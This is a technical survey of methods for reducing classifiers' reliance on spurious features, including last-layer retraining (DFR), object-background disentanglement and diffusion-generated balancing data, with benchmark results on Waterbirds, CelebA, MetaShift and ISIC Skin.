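1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
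2. Discard the last layer and compute h(x) for a held-out set with group labels, usually the validation set. Rescale every neural feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the data used for refitting.
3. Draw a balanced subsample B by keeping every example of the smallest group and an equal number of random examples from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression to B with an L1 penalty.
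5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different subsamples and average the resulting weights.

For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the fourth step solves:

minimise over w, b: ‖w‖₁ + C · Σ_{(x, y) in B} ln(1 + e^(−y(w·z(x) + b)))

z(x) is the rescaled feature vector, w holds one weight per neural feature, b is a constant, and ‖w‖₁ is the same penalty that made the last layers of Wong and colleagues sparse. A smaller C strengthens this penalty. C is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it from seven values between 0.01 and 1 by fitting on one half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted on the whole validation set.

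Because the groups in B are balanced, with half the waterbirds on land and half on water, the background does not help predict the class. New weights can then correct the predictions without changing the extractor, as in the earlier example with two features.

The penalty matters because B is small. The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, so B has 4 × 133 = 532 images, while ResNet-50 has 2,048 neural features. A linear classifier with more features than examples can usually fit every label exactly, sometimes by using features that match the labels by chance. Without the L1 penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging helps because each subsample leaves out most of the larger groups. On CelebA, a single fit reached about 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%.

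Retraining more of the network on the same balanced data did not help. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 93.1% on Waterbirds by retraining either the last layer or the last two, 90.7% by retraining the last block of layers, and 35.6% by retraining the whole network from scratch. A few hundred images are enough to choose weights for existing features but far too few to learn the features from scratch.

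### Results on the benchmarks

Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on two text datasets, using BERT. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are the spurious cue for contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are the spurious cue. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives extra weight to examples an earlier network misclassified.

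| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| JTT | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Training set, and validation set for tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR | Validation set, for the last layer and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

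DFR came close to group DRO or beat it on three datasets and was 3 points behind on MultiNLI. It needed no group labels for the training set, so on Waterbirds it used 1,199 group labels, compared with 5,994 for group DRO. Spread Spurious Attribute, which has access to the same labels as DFR, did better on CelebA and MultiNLI and worse on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, the differences between these methods are too small to distinguish from noise.

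The comparison with JTT is less even because JTT uses the validation labels only to choose its settings, while DFR also fits weights to them. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should use them to improve the model. Later methods reduce the need for balanced data.

The gains came with a drop in average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the training set. It fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments, and by less than a point on MultiNLI.

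DFR's performance depends only weakly on how well the original network performs. One Waterbirds network, trained with stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1%. Retraining its last layer raised this to 88.0%.

### Why the data should be new to the network

These benchmarks also have group labels for the training set, so one could fit the new last layer to a balanced part of it. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this with two feature extractors, one trained on the whole training set and the other on the training set without some or all of the minority groups.

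| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer fitted to training data, extractor trained on all groups | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Last layer fitted to training data, extractor trained without minority groups | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
| Last layer fitted to validation data, extractor trained on all groups | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

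On CelebA, leaving the blond men out of the extractor's training data raised worst-group accuracy by more than 8 points. This happens because an extractor trained on rare examples may memorise them. If it memorises the 56 waterbirds on land, for example, their feature vectors differ from those of new waterbirds on land, and the last layer is fitted to points in a different part of feature space from the test points. If the extractor is trained without the minority examples, their feature vectors have the same distribution as those of new minority examples.

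Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds by plotting the features along the two directions in which they varied most. The minority-group features from the refitting data overlapped with those from the test data when the extractor had not been trained on the refitting data, but were separate from them when it had.

On Waterbirds, the validation set may also have given the better last layer because it has more rare examples, with 133 waterbirds on land compared to 56 in the training set. This can't be the general explanation, because the validation set also gave the better last layer on CelebA, where it has only 182 blond men and the training set has 1,387.

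### Earlier work on retraining the classifier

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) had already retrained only the classifier in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, for datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others. One of their methods refits the whole last layer on training data, drawing every class equally often. Another multiplies each class's row of W by a single number.

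Neither method targets spurious features. Refitting with the classes sampled equally often still leaves most waterbirds pictured on water, and rescaling a whole row of weights does not change how much the bird counts relative to the background. When Kirichenko and colleagues tried both methods on Waterbirds, refitting reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.5% and rescaling reached 40.0%.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2020) came closer to DFR in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, where they retrained the classifier, or corrected its decision threshold, to reduce errors on subgroups. But they used a subset of the training data, which Kirichenko and colleagues found worked less well than held-out data. DFR's main additions were therefore the held-out data, the balanced subsamples and the evidence about what the features contain.

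Subsampling can matter as much as the choice of data. Instead of subsampling, one can keep every example and draw from each group equally often, which repeats rare examples many times. In the CelebA validation set, each blond man would then appear about 47 times as often as each woman who is not blond. Refitting this way on validation data reached 67.7% on CelebA, compared with 88.3% for DFR. A last layer with thousands of weights may fit the few repeated faces individually. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of subsampling, because DFR also used the L1 penalty and averaging. On Waterbirds, where the validation set is more balanced, the gap was less than 4 points.

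### Background and texture on ImageNet

ImageNet has no group labels, so Kirichenko and colleagues used edited images as feedback. They refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 on the mixture of images described earlier and, separately, on only ImageNet-9 objects with random backgrounds. The second refit also improved accuracy on objects pasted onto paintings, which were not in the refitting data.

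They then gave the test objects seven new backgrounds, including plain colours and paintings. The share of images whose prediction stayed the same rose from 87.5% with a last layer fitted to ordinary photographs to 92.4% with the refitted one. On random backgrounds, the share of predictions that matched the background's class instead of the object's fell from 14.8% to 11.2%. So the refit reduced the background's influence, but much of it remained.

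ImageNet networks also rely on texture. Researchers measure this with images whose shape and texture come from different classes, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with the original textures replaced by those of paintings. The table compares this with training the whole network on the same images. ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

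| ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 21.4 | 76.0 | 39.8 |
| Whole network trained on Stylized ImageNet | 81.4 | 60.3 | 38.1 |
| Whole network trained on both | 34.7 | 74.6 | 45.7 |
| New last layer fitted to Stylized ImageNet | 34.0 | 65.1 | 36.7 |
| New last layer fitted to both | 30.6 | 74.5 | 40.7 |

The new last layers raised the shape bias by 9 to 13 points, so the ImageNet network had learned some shape features but made little use of them. But no refit came close to the 81.4% shape bias of a network trained on stylised images alone, so the extractor limits how far reweighting can reduce reliance on texture. The refits took only minutes on a single graphics processor once the feature vectors had been computed.

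### How much does group-robust training improve the features?

If ERM already learns the core features, group DRO may succeed because it trains a better last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained networks with ERM, group DRO and simpler methods that reweight groups or classes, then retrained the last layer of every network with DFR. If group DRO learned better features, its networks should still perform better after this retraining.

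The table gives the results for ERM and for group DRO with early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best on the worst validation group. FMOW consists of satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, grouped by region of the world. This version of CivilComments has only four groups, so its scores are not comparable with those above.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | ERM, new last layer | Group DRO | Group DRO, new last layer |
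|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| FMOW | 31.4 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.5 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

Group DRO led ERM by nearly 47 points on CelebA before the refit and by less than 2 after it. No group-robust method kept a lead of more than about 2 points on any dataset. The best group DRO networks gained nothing from a new last layer, which suggests that their original last layer was already close to optimal. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly improve the weights on the features rather than the features themselves.

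DFR is an imperfect measure of feature quality, however. On CivilComments, it lowered group DRO's accuracy by 3 points, so it does not always find the best last layer, and small differences after the refit mean little. On FMOW, some of the 10-point gain may come from fitting the last layer to newer images, because the validation and test images are more recent than the training images. DFR helped less on chest X-rays, which later medical tests examined more closely.

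The length of training also had little effect on the quality of the features. On every dataset, five or fewer passes through the training data were enough for nearly the best accuracy after the refit. Further ERM training did not lower that accuracy, though it could make the original classifier worse on the rare groups. Networks may therefore come to rely more on spurious features late in training without losing information about the core ones.

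### Architecture and pretraining

The choice of network made a much larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 on FMOW, using many architectures and kinds of pretraining. Networks with higher average accuracy before the refit also had higher worst-group accuracy after it, and the relationship was nearly linear. On CelebA, each extra point of average accuracy corresponded to about 4.6 extra points of worst-group accuracy. Convolutional networks and transformers followed the same pattern.

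The best results came from ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k. With ordinary ERM and a new last layer, it reached 97.2% on Waterbirds, 92.2% on CelebA and 50.6% on FMOW. These were the highest published scores in 2022, and the stronger network contributed more to them than any special training method did.

Pretraining mattered most where the training set was small or hard to learn from. After the refit, a ResNet-50 that started from random weights reached 56% on Waterbirds, 86% on CelebA and 28% on FMOW. One pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs reached 94%, 88% and 44%. Pretraining without labels gave 85% to 89% on Waterbirds. Strong weight decay and data augmentation were not necessary for good features on most of the datasets.

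On Waterbirds, pretraining can replace training on the task. One ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 94% with a new last layer without using the Waterbirds training set, and 94.3% after training on it. ImageNet-22k has separate classes for many of the bird species in Waterbirds, so Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. Training on the task helped more on CelebA, where it raised the best score from 88.3% to 92.2%.

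They also used DFR to fit a last layer that predicts the spurious attribute instead of the class. On CelebA, training made gender harder to predict from the features of many networks. On Waterbirds and FMOW, training had no consistent effect, so the spurious information remained in the feature vector. DFR does not remove it either, since it changes only the weight the last layer gives each feature.

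## Splitting the feature vector into object and background parts, from 2021

Deep Feature Reweighting changes how much each feature counts but not the features themselves, so a single neuron can still respond to both the bird and the water. In *Invariant Learning via Diffusion Dreamed Distribution Shifts*, Kattakinda, Levine and Feizi (2022) instead trained a network to keep object and background in separate parts of the feature vector. This requires images in which the two vary independently, with labels for both. Such photographs are hard to find, and two of the three researchers had already worked on collecting them in an earlier project.

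### FOCUS: familiar objects in uncommon settings

A search for "ship" returns mostly ships on water, and datasets built from such searches have the same bias. For the *FOCUS* dataset, Kattakinda and Feizi (2022, first published in 2021) searched for unusual settings by name. They combined ten kinds of object (truck, car, plane, ship, cat, dog, horse, deer, frog and bird) with phrases such as "in fog", "at night" and "on water", and collected about 37,000 images.

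Many of these images showed the wrong object or the wrong setting, and a search for "car in rain" doesn't specify the time of day or the location. Crowd workers therefore labelled the time of day, the weather and the locations in each image. They worked through batches of 25 images, including two with known answers. Two workers labelled each image, and Kattakinda and Feizi kept the labels of whichever worker did better on the two known images. At $0.67 a batch, the labelling cost about six cents per new image, plus bonuses.

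About 21,000 images remained. Night, rain, snow and fog count as uncommon for every object. A location counts as uncommon for an object if few images show the two together, as with ships on grass. "Plane on water" also counts as uncommon, because ImageNet's two plane classes cover only airliners and warplanes, which are rarely on water.

Kattakinda and Feizi concede that the choice of locations is subjective. To support it, they measured how often images from each location produced activations unlike those of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Uncommon locations generally had higher rates, but not always. They give "bird indoors" as an example of an uncommon location, yet it had the lowest rate of any location for birds.

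They then tested eight networks trained on other data. A prediction was correct if the network's top ImageNet class belonged to the right one of the ten objects, so any kind of dog counted as "dog". Of the images, 14,144 had no uncommon attribute, 5,974 had one, 674 had two and 21 had three. (These add up to 20,813, not the total of 23,902 printed beside them.) Every network did worse on images with one uncommon attribute than on those with none, and worse still on those with two. The accuracy gap between images with no uncommon attribute and all the others ranged from 21.6 points for CLIP to 29.8 for ResNet-50.

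The table shows the gap for each attribute, which is the accuracy on images where that attribute is common minus the accuracy on images where it is uncommon.

| Gap in accuracy (points) | Time of day | Weather | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9 | 23 | 20 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| ViT-B/16 | 11 | 17 | 19 |
| CLIP | 0 | 17 | 15 |

Only the location gap comes close to measuring reliance on the background, because rain, fog and darkness also make the object harder to see. But the object can also change with the location. A plane photographed on water is usually a seaplane, which has no ImageNet class, so a network may fail to recognise it because of the plane rather than the water.

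*Dataset Interfaces* (2023) describes the same problem with plates. In ImageNet, plates usually hold food, but searching Bing for a plate with utensils, or prompting an image generator for one, gives almost only empty plates. If a classifier does worse on these images, the cause may be the missing food rather than the utensils.

### Fine-tuning on FOCUS

Kattakinda and Feizi also used FOCUS for training. Like Kirichenko and colleagues, they tuned only the last layer, but they used a random 70% of the images instead of balanced groups. All seven networks they tuned improved on the images with uncommon attributes in the remaining 30%. ViT-B/16 improved the most, by 40 points on images with one uncommon attribute and 56 points on images with two. The 56-point gain comes from only about 200 test images.

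Heat maps suggest that a ResNet-50 relied more on the object after tuning. Before tuning, for example, it classified a cat in water as a brown bear and hardly used the cat's head. Afterwards, it used the head and predicted "tabby cat". But tuning also trains a network to choose only among ten objects. The test counts any other ImageNet class, such as "seashore", as an error, so some of the gain may come from networks no longer predicting those classes.

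FOCUS is too small to train a deep network from scratch, so Kattakinda and Feizi used it to train three classifiers that label the time of day, weather and location in other datasets. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the classifiers agreed with crowd workers 74% of the time on time of day, 71% on weather and 75% on location. They can label the backgrounds of a million photographs at almost no cost, but about one label in four is in doubt. Labeling existing photographs also does not add the missing ones of ships on grass.

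### D3S: generated images with two labels

An image generator can supply both unusual combinations of object and background and their labels. D3S (Diffusion Dreamed Distribution Shifts) consists of images made with Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. For each image, Kattakinda and colleagues pasted an example of the object onto a background template, then gave Stable Diffusion this collage as a guide, together with a text prompt.

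The resulting 120,000 images pair the 1,000 ImageNet classes with ten backgrounds, with an average of 12 images per pair. People checked 17,866 of the images. The accuracy of the remaining labels depends on how well the generated images match their prompts.

The method for splitting the features depends on the object providing little or no information about the background, which is the case here because every object appears on every kind of background. In the Waterbirds training set, the background nearly always matches the bird, so features that reveal the bird must also reveal a good deal about the background. A training objective that prevented this would also damage the bird features.

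### Wasserstein disentanglement

Kattakinda and colleagues divided the 2,048 neural features of the network into 1,798 object features, Z_fg, and 250 background features, Z_bg. Each image has an object label L_fg and a background label L_bg. The aim is:

I(Z_fg; L_bg) = I(Z_bg; L_fg) = 0

I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. In that case, no classifier could predict the background from the object features better than by guessing.

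Mutual information is difficult to estimate for vectors with hundreds of entries, so the method replaces it with a distance. Z_fg and L_bg are independent exactly when their joint distribution P(Z_fg, L_bg) equals the product P(Z_fg)·P(L_bg). Kattakinda and colleagues measure how far apart these two distributions are with the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. An equivalent definition is easier to turn into a training objective:

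distance(P, Q) = max over C of [mean of C under P − mean of C under Q]

C is any function whose slope is at most 1 everywhere. In practice, C is a second neural network, called a critic, trained to give high values to samples from P and low values to samples from Q. Without the slope limit, the critic could increase the difference indefinitely by scaling up its output. A gradient penalty approximately enforces the limit by adding a loss term that penalizes slopes different from 1.

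The critic needs samples from both distributions. Pairing each image's object features with its own background label gives samples from the joint distribution. Shuffling the background labels within a batch pairs each feature vector with the label of a random image, which gives samples from the product distribution.

There are two critics, one for each direction:

D_fg = mean C_fg(Z_fg, L_bg) − mean C_fg(Z_fg, shuffled L_bg)

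D_bg = mean C_bg(Z_bg, L_fg) − mean C_bg(Z_bg, shuffled L_fg)

In outline, the network then minimises:

ℓ(object prediction from Z_fg, L_fg) + ℓ(background prediction from Z_bg, L_bg) + λ·(D_fg + D_bg)

(Kattakinda and colleagues describe both critics, but their printed loss includes only the one for the object features.) The first two terms are ordinary classification losses, which keep each part of the vector useful. Without them, the network could minimize D_fg and D_bg by making every feature constant. The constant λ sets the weight of the separation terms. While the network is trained to shrink D_fg and D_bg, the critics are trained to make them as large as the gradient penalty allows. If a trace of the background remains in the object features, a good critic detects it, and the network's next update reduces it.

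### How well the two parts separate

To see what each part of the vector contained, Kattakinda and colleagues fitted linear probes to it.

| Accuracy (%) | Predicting the object | Predicting the background |
|---|---|---|
| From object features | 82.9 | 45.6 |
| From background features | 2.4 | 93.8 |
| By guessing | 0.1 | about 10 |

The background features contain little information about the object, although 2.4% accuracy is still 24 times chance for 1,000 classes. The object features contain much more information about the background than they should, since the aim was zero. If the ten backgrounds are equally common, 45.6% accuracy requires at least 0.6 bits of mutual information by Fano's inequality, out of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the background completely. A classifier more flexible than a linear one might extract more.

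The choice of distance may be one reason. Suppose a single object feature equals 1 when the background is water and 0 when it is land, with both equally common. If the labels are also coded as 1 and 0, the Wasserstein distance is 0.5, because half of the probability has to move a distance of 1. If the feature equals 0.01 on water instead, the distance falls to 0.005, so the penalty almost disappears. The mutual information is still one bit, since the feature still identifies the background perfectly, and a linear classifier can use it by giving it a large weight. A small Wasserstein distance therefore doesn't guarantee that little information remains, although a distance of zero does guarantee independence.

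The generated images may be partly responsible too. Stable Diffusion redraws the object together with its surroundings, so a dog on snow may have bluer fur or a different pose from a dog on grass. Features that describe the dog accurately would then also contain information about the background. Some of the 45.6% would reflect a real link between object and background in D3S, and no training method could remove that link from the features without discarding information about the object.

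### A task with a broken correlation

Kattakinda and colleagues next trained classifiers on a task in which object and background were strongly correlated, and tested them on images where the correlation no longer held. They compared their separated features with the features of a baseline network trained on ImageNet.

| Accuracy (%) | Separated features | ImageNet baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 95.88 | 78.44 |
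| Predicting the background | 90.36 | 6.49 |
| Predicting the object | 97.4 | 91.71 |

The new method's average is more than 17 points higher, but most of the gain comes from predicting the background. The baseline's 6.49% accuracy on that task is below the 10% that random guessing would give even if all ten backgrounds were possible. This would be expected if its classifier had learned to infer the background from the object, which misled it once the correlation broke. The separated features therefore did prevent a spurious correlation from dominating the predictions, but here the object was the spurious cue for predicting the background.

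The last row matters more for judging whether a network can recognise an object without relying on the background. The gain there is still substantial at 5.7 points, with errors falling from 8.3% to 2.6%, but the separation may not account for all of it. The method learned its features from D3S images and their background labels, which a network trained on ImageNet did not have. An ordinary network trained on D3S would be a closer comparison.

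The baseline did better on ImageNet images. Kattakinda and colleagues also acknowledge a poor result on the Backgrounds Challenge, an earlier benchmark that tests classifiers on photographs with artificially changed backgrounds. This is the more serious problem, because the method was designed to handle changed backgrounds. The poor result suggests that the features work partly because of the particular look of Stable Diffusion's images. Since training used only ten backgrounds, the model may also have learned to ignore those ten rather than backgrounds in general.

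Later researchers tried to separate object and background information linearly in networks that had already been trained. Others dropped the split but kept the generated images, and retrained the whole classifier on them.

### Diffusion Driven Balancing: a new object on the old background

The most direct use of generated images is to fill in the rare groups. In *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (2024), for example, the training set has many cats on beds, so Stable Diffusion adds dogs on beds. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, developed this into a method called Diffusion Driven Balancing (DDB). It keeps the background of a photograph and replaces the object, turning a landbird on land into a waterbird on land. It has five steps:

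1. Train a network with ERM and select the images in each class with the lowest loss, which mostly belong to the majority groups.
2. Learn a new "word" for each class from a few example images. Stable Diffusion's own vocabulary may not capture what makes a bird a waterbird, so this step, called textual inversion, searches for the word embedding that best reproduces the examples.
3. Use a segmentation network to mark the object in each selected image, and have Stable Diffusion repaint only that region, using the word for the other class.
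4. Discard the failures.
5. Retrain the network on the original and new images together, giving extra weight to the new ones.

The fourth step applies two tests. First, the ERM network's probability for the old class must fall below its average for real training images of that class, which rules out images that barely changed. Second, the repainted region must contribute enough to the new class's score. DDB measures this contribution with integrated gradients, which add up each pixel's effect on the score as the original image gradually changes into the new one.

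The first test could discard good images, since a network that relies on the background may stay confident in the old class even when the new bird is well drawn. The threshold is probably lenient, though, because networks tend to be very confident about their own training images.

On Waterbirds, the method repainted 1,300 landbirds as waterbirds and discarded 531 of the results. The remaining 769, nearly all on land, were added to the 56 real waterbirds on land. In the conference version, *DDB: Diffusion Driven Balancing to Address Spurious Correlations* (2025), worst-group accuracy was 93.0% on Waterbirds, about the same as DFR's, and 85.8% on CelebA, 2.5 points below DFR's. Without the discarding step, these figures fell to 91.3% and 81.7%. DDB needs no group labels for the training set, but it uses labelled validation images for tuning and sometimes as examples for textual inversion.

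The reported standard deviation of 0.1 on Waterbirds understates the uncertainty in the result, because it covers only repeated runs of the retraining phase. The choice of examples for textual inversion mattered much more. Yazdan Parast and colleagues reached 93% with 30 examples, but only 89.9% with 20 and 90.3% with 40. Without textual inversion, they reached 88.9%.

### The same object on new backgrounds

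Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, do the reverse, keeping the object and repainting everything else. For Waterbirds, their generator places each training bird in front of an ocean, a lake, mountains and a forest. They then paste the original bird back over the result, so it hardly changes. This avoids much of the uncertainty about redrawn objects in D3S.

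They also use the new images differently. Before the network learns any class labels, it learns to give similar feature vectors to two versions of the same bird on different backgrounds. For a version with projected feature vector z and its partner z⁺, the loss is:

−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ_n exp(sim(z, z_n)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant set to 0.2, and the sum runs over all the other images in the batch, including the partner. The loss is small when z is close to its partner and far from the rest. If one version shows the bird in front of water and its partner shows it in a forest, the background doesn't help match them, so the network has to use the bird. This objective discourages the network from representing the background at all, whereas Wasserstein disentanglement gives the background its own part of the vector.

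The network then trains on the class labels, first with equal weight on every group and later with group DRO. Yadav and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds. Accuracy was 89.6% when they skipped matching the versions and trained directly on the generated images. The learning rates mattered more, as accuracy fell to 85.8% when the early layers learned as fast as the last one.

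It is unclear how they grouped the new images. They write that each version's group depends on its new background. With two land and two water scenes per bird, that rule would put about 2,200 waterbirds on land, but their table lists 280, exactly five times the original 56. In the table, they may have grouped the new versions by the original photograph's background.

### Comparing the two with DFR

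Both papers also report results on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs. In training, the cats appear with sofas and beds and the dogs with benches and bikes, while every test image includes a shelf. The two papers report different performance for DDB.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, DDB paper | Waterbirds, Yadav and colleagues | MetaShift, DDB paper | MetaShift, Yadav and colleagues |
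|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.6 | 70.8 | 67.0 | 61.3 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| DDB | 93.0 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 78.2 |
| Object kept, background repainted | – | 92.5 | – | 81.7 |

Yadav and colleagues list DDB at 4.6 points below its published score on Waterbirds. By the published scores, DDB would be slightly ahead of their method on Waterbirds and slightly behind on MetaShift, where their results had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across runs. Neither replacing the object nor replacing the background is clearly better.

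Neither method clearly beats DFR on Waterbirds either, although DFR needs no generated images. Yadav and colleagues also used a third dataset, photographs of foxes and wolves from a collection called NICO++, with autumn and dim scenes kept for testing. Their method and DFR performed about the same on it, scoring 87.4% and 87.3%, each with a standard deviation of nearly 4 points.

MetaShift is the exception. The method's best result there is more than 8 points above DFR's best, probably because DFR had little held-out data. The MetaShift validation set described by Yadav and colleagues has only 34 cats and 47 dogs. If DFR used the same split, it had 81 images for fitting a new last layer, compared with 532 in each balanced subsample on Waterbirds. Generated images seem most useful where balanced photographs are scarce.

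## Whether core and spurious features really come apart, from 2023

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes that the feature vector h(x) contains the core features and that a new last layer can use them without also using the spurious ones. Earlier results leave some doubt about the second assumption. The strict reviewer of FIND's word clouds could not remove gendered features from the abuse classifier without making it worse at detecting abuse. Even after Wasserstein disentanglement, a linear probe could predict the background from the object features 45.6% of the time.

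### Mixed neurons in skin images

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to ISIC Skin, which has 20,394 photographs of malignant and benign skin lesions. Coloured patches on the skin appear in 8,349 of the 17,881 benign images and in none of the 2,513 malignant ones. Refitting on balanced groups requires malignant images with patches, so Le and colleagues pasted patches onto 60 malignant images for validation and 479 for testing. The validation set then had 60 images in each of the four groups.

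| Accuracy on ISIC Skin (%) | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst under ERM. After the refit, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose only to 77.7%.

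It is also doubtful that the patches caused the original errors. The image counts add up only if the 479 malignant test images with a patch are copies of the 479 without one. Under ERM, adding a patch to these images changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the patch cannot explain why the network missed about a third of them. Class imbalance is a more likely cause, because the training set has more than seven benign images for every malignant one. Refitting on equal numbers of both would make the network more likely to predict "malignant", which would also explain why the refitted network did worse on benign lesions without a patch.

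After the refit, pasting a patch onto the same malignant lesions raised accuracy by nearly 13 points. The new last layer seems to use pasted patches as evidence of malignancy. In the refitting data, every patch on a malignant lesion is pasted and every patch on a benign lesion is real, so the layer may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones. If so, balancing the groups replaced one spurious correlation with another.

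Le and colleagues looked for the remaining influence of the patches in individual neurons. DFR's L1 penalty had set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on ISIC Skin, which leaves about 80 of ResNet-50's 2,048 neural features, and 65% on Waterbirds. Using heat maps of single neurons, they found three kinds of neuron:

- Spurious-only neurons respond to patches or to irrelevant areas such as the edge of the image. Le and colleagues found them among the neurons with zero weight after the refit.
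- Core-only neurons respond to the lesion even when a patch is present. Some of them had large weights after the refit.
- Mixed neurons respond to the lesion when it appears alone, but switch to the patch when there is one. DFR kept some of these.

Maps for the whole classifier are consistent with this. After the refit, more of the activation fell on the lesion, but the patch still stood out in some images. Le and colleagues concede that the maps may be inaccurate, and Adebayo and colleagues had found that heat maps can highlight a hospital tag even when the network does not use it. Le and colleagues do not say how many neurons were mixed, and they leave open whether logistic regression chose the wrong neurons or ERM had not learned the core features well enough.

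### Separating a linear mixture

A mixed neuron does not necessarily defeat a linear last layer. Suppose a network has two neural features:

h₁ = core + spurious

h₂ = spurious

With the values of +1 and −1 from the earlier example, a waterbird on land has h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −1, and a landbird on water has h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. A last layer with weights of 1 and −1 can compute h₁ − h₂, which equals the core value exactly. If a reviewer deletes h₂ because it responds only to the background, the last layer can no longer subtract the background's contribution from h₁, and the two birds become indistinguishable.

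Subtraction works here because the core and spurious features are added together. In the skin images, a patch seems to replace a mixed neuron's response to the lesion instead of adding to it. Subtracting the patch would not recover that response, so the last layer would need other neurons that still respond to the lesion.

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, compared deletion with a learned linear transformation. They used Waterbirds and three pretrained networks, which they did not train further: a ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network called RegNetY, and DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels. For each neuron i they computed a heat map a_i of how much each pixel affected it, and used a mask of the bird to calculate a score:

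s_i = average over the training images of (mean of |a_i| on the bird − mean of |a_i| on the background)

They then kept only the neurons with the highest scores and fitted a linear classifier to them. On the ResNet-50, keeping the top 100 neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. Deleting the lower-scoring neurons also helped on RegNetY, but it made the results worse on DINOv2, probably because few of DINOv2's neurons were purely core or purely spurious.

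Darbinyan and colleagues tested whether single neurons matter at all by randomly rotating the feature space, so that each new coordinate mixed all the old ones, and repeating the selection. The results for ResNet-50 and RegNetY became much worse. So in these two networks, the spurious information is partly aligned with individual neurons, but not closely enough that deleting neurons removes it.

Their alternative is a linear autoencoder, which maps the feature vector z to three shorter vectors and then reconstructs z from them. The vector z_y should contain what predicts the class, z_c what predicts the background, and z_n everything else. With y as the class and c as the background, training minimises:

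ce(ŷ, y) + ce(ĉ, c) + 10·‖ẑ − z‖ + 50·HSIC(z_y, z_c)

The first two terms are the usual classification losses for predicting the class from z_y and the background from z_c. The third penalises errors in the reconstruction ẑ. The last term, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), measures the statistical dependence between z_y and z_c. Wasserstein disentanglement also penalises dependence, but it trains the network, whereas the autoencoder only applies a linear map to features the network has already learned. Darbinyan and colleagues repeat the rare examples so that all four groups are equally common. Otherwise class and background would be correlated, and the HSIC term would penalise the autoencoder for keeping useful information about the bird.

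| Features given to the linear classifier, ResNet-50 | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 83.1 | 60.2 |
| 100 highest-scoring neurons | 88.0 | 67.7 |
| 300 highest-scoring coordinates after a random rotation | 81.4 | 55.8 |
| Core part z_y | 91.2 | 78.7 |
| 20 principal components of z_y | 93.9 | 81.7 |
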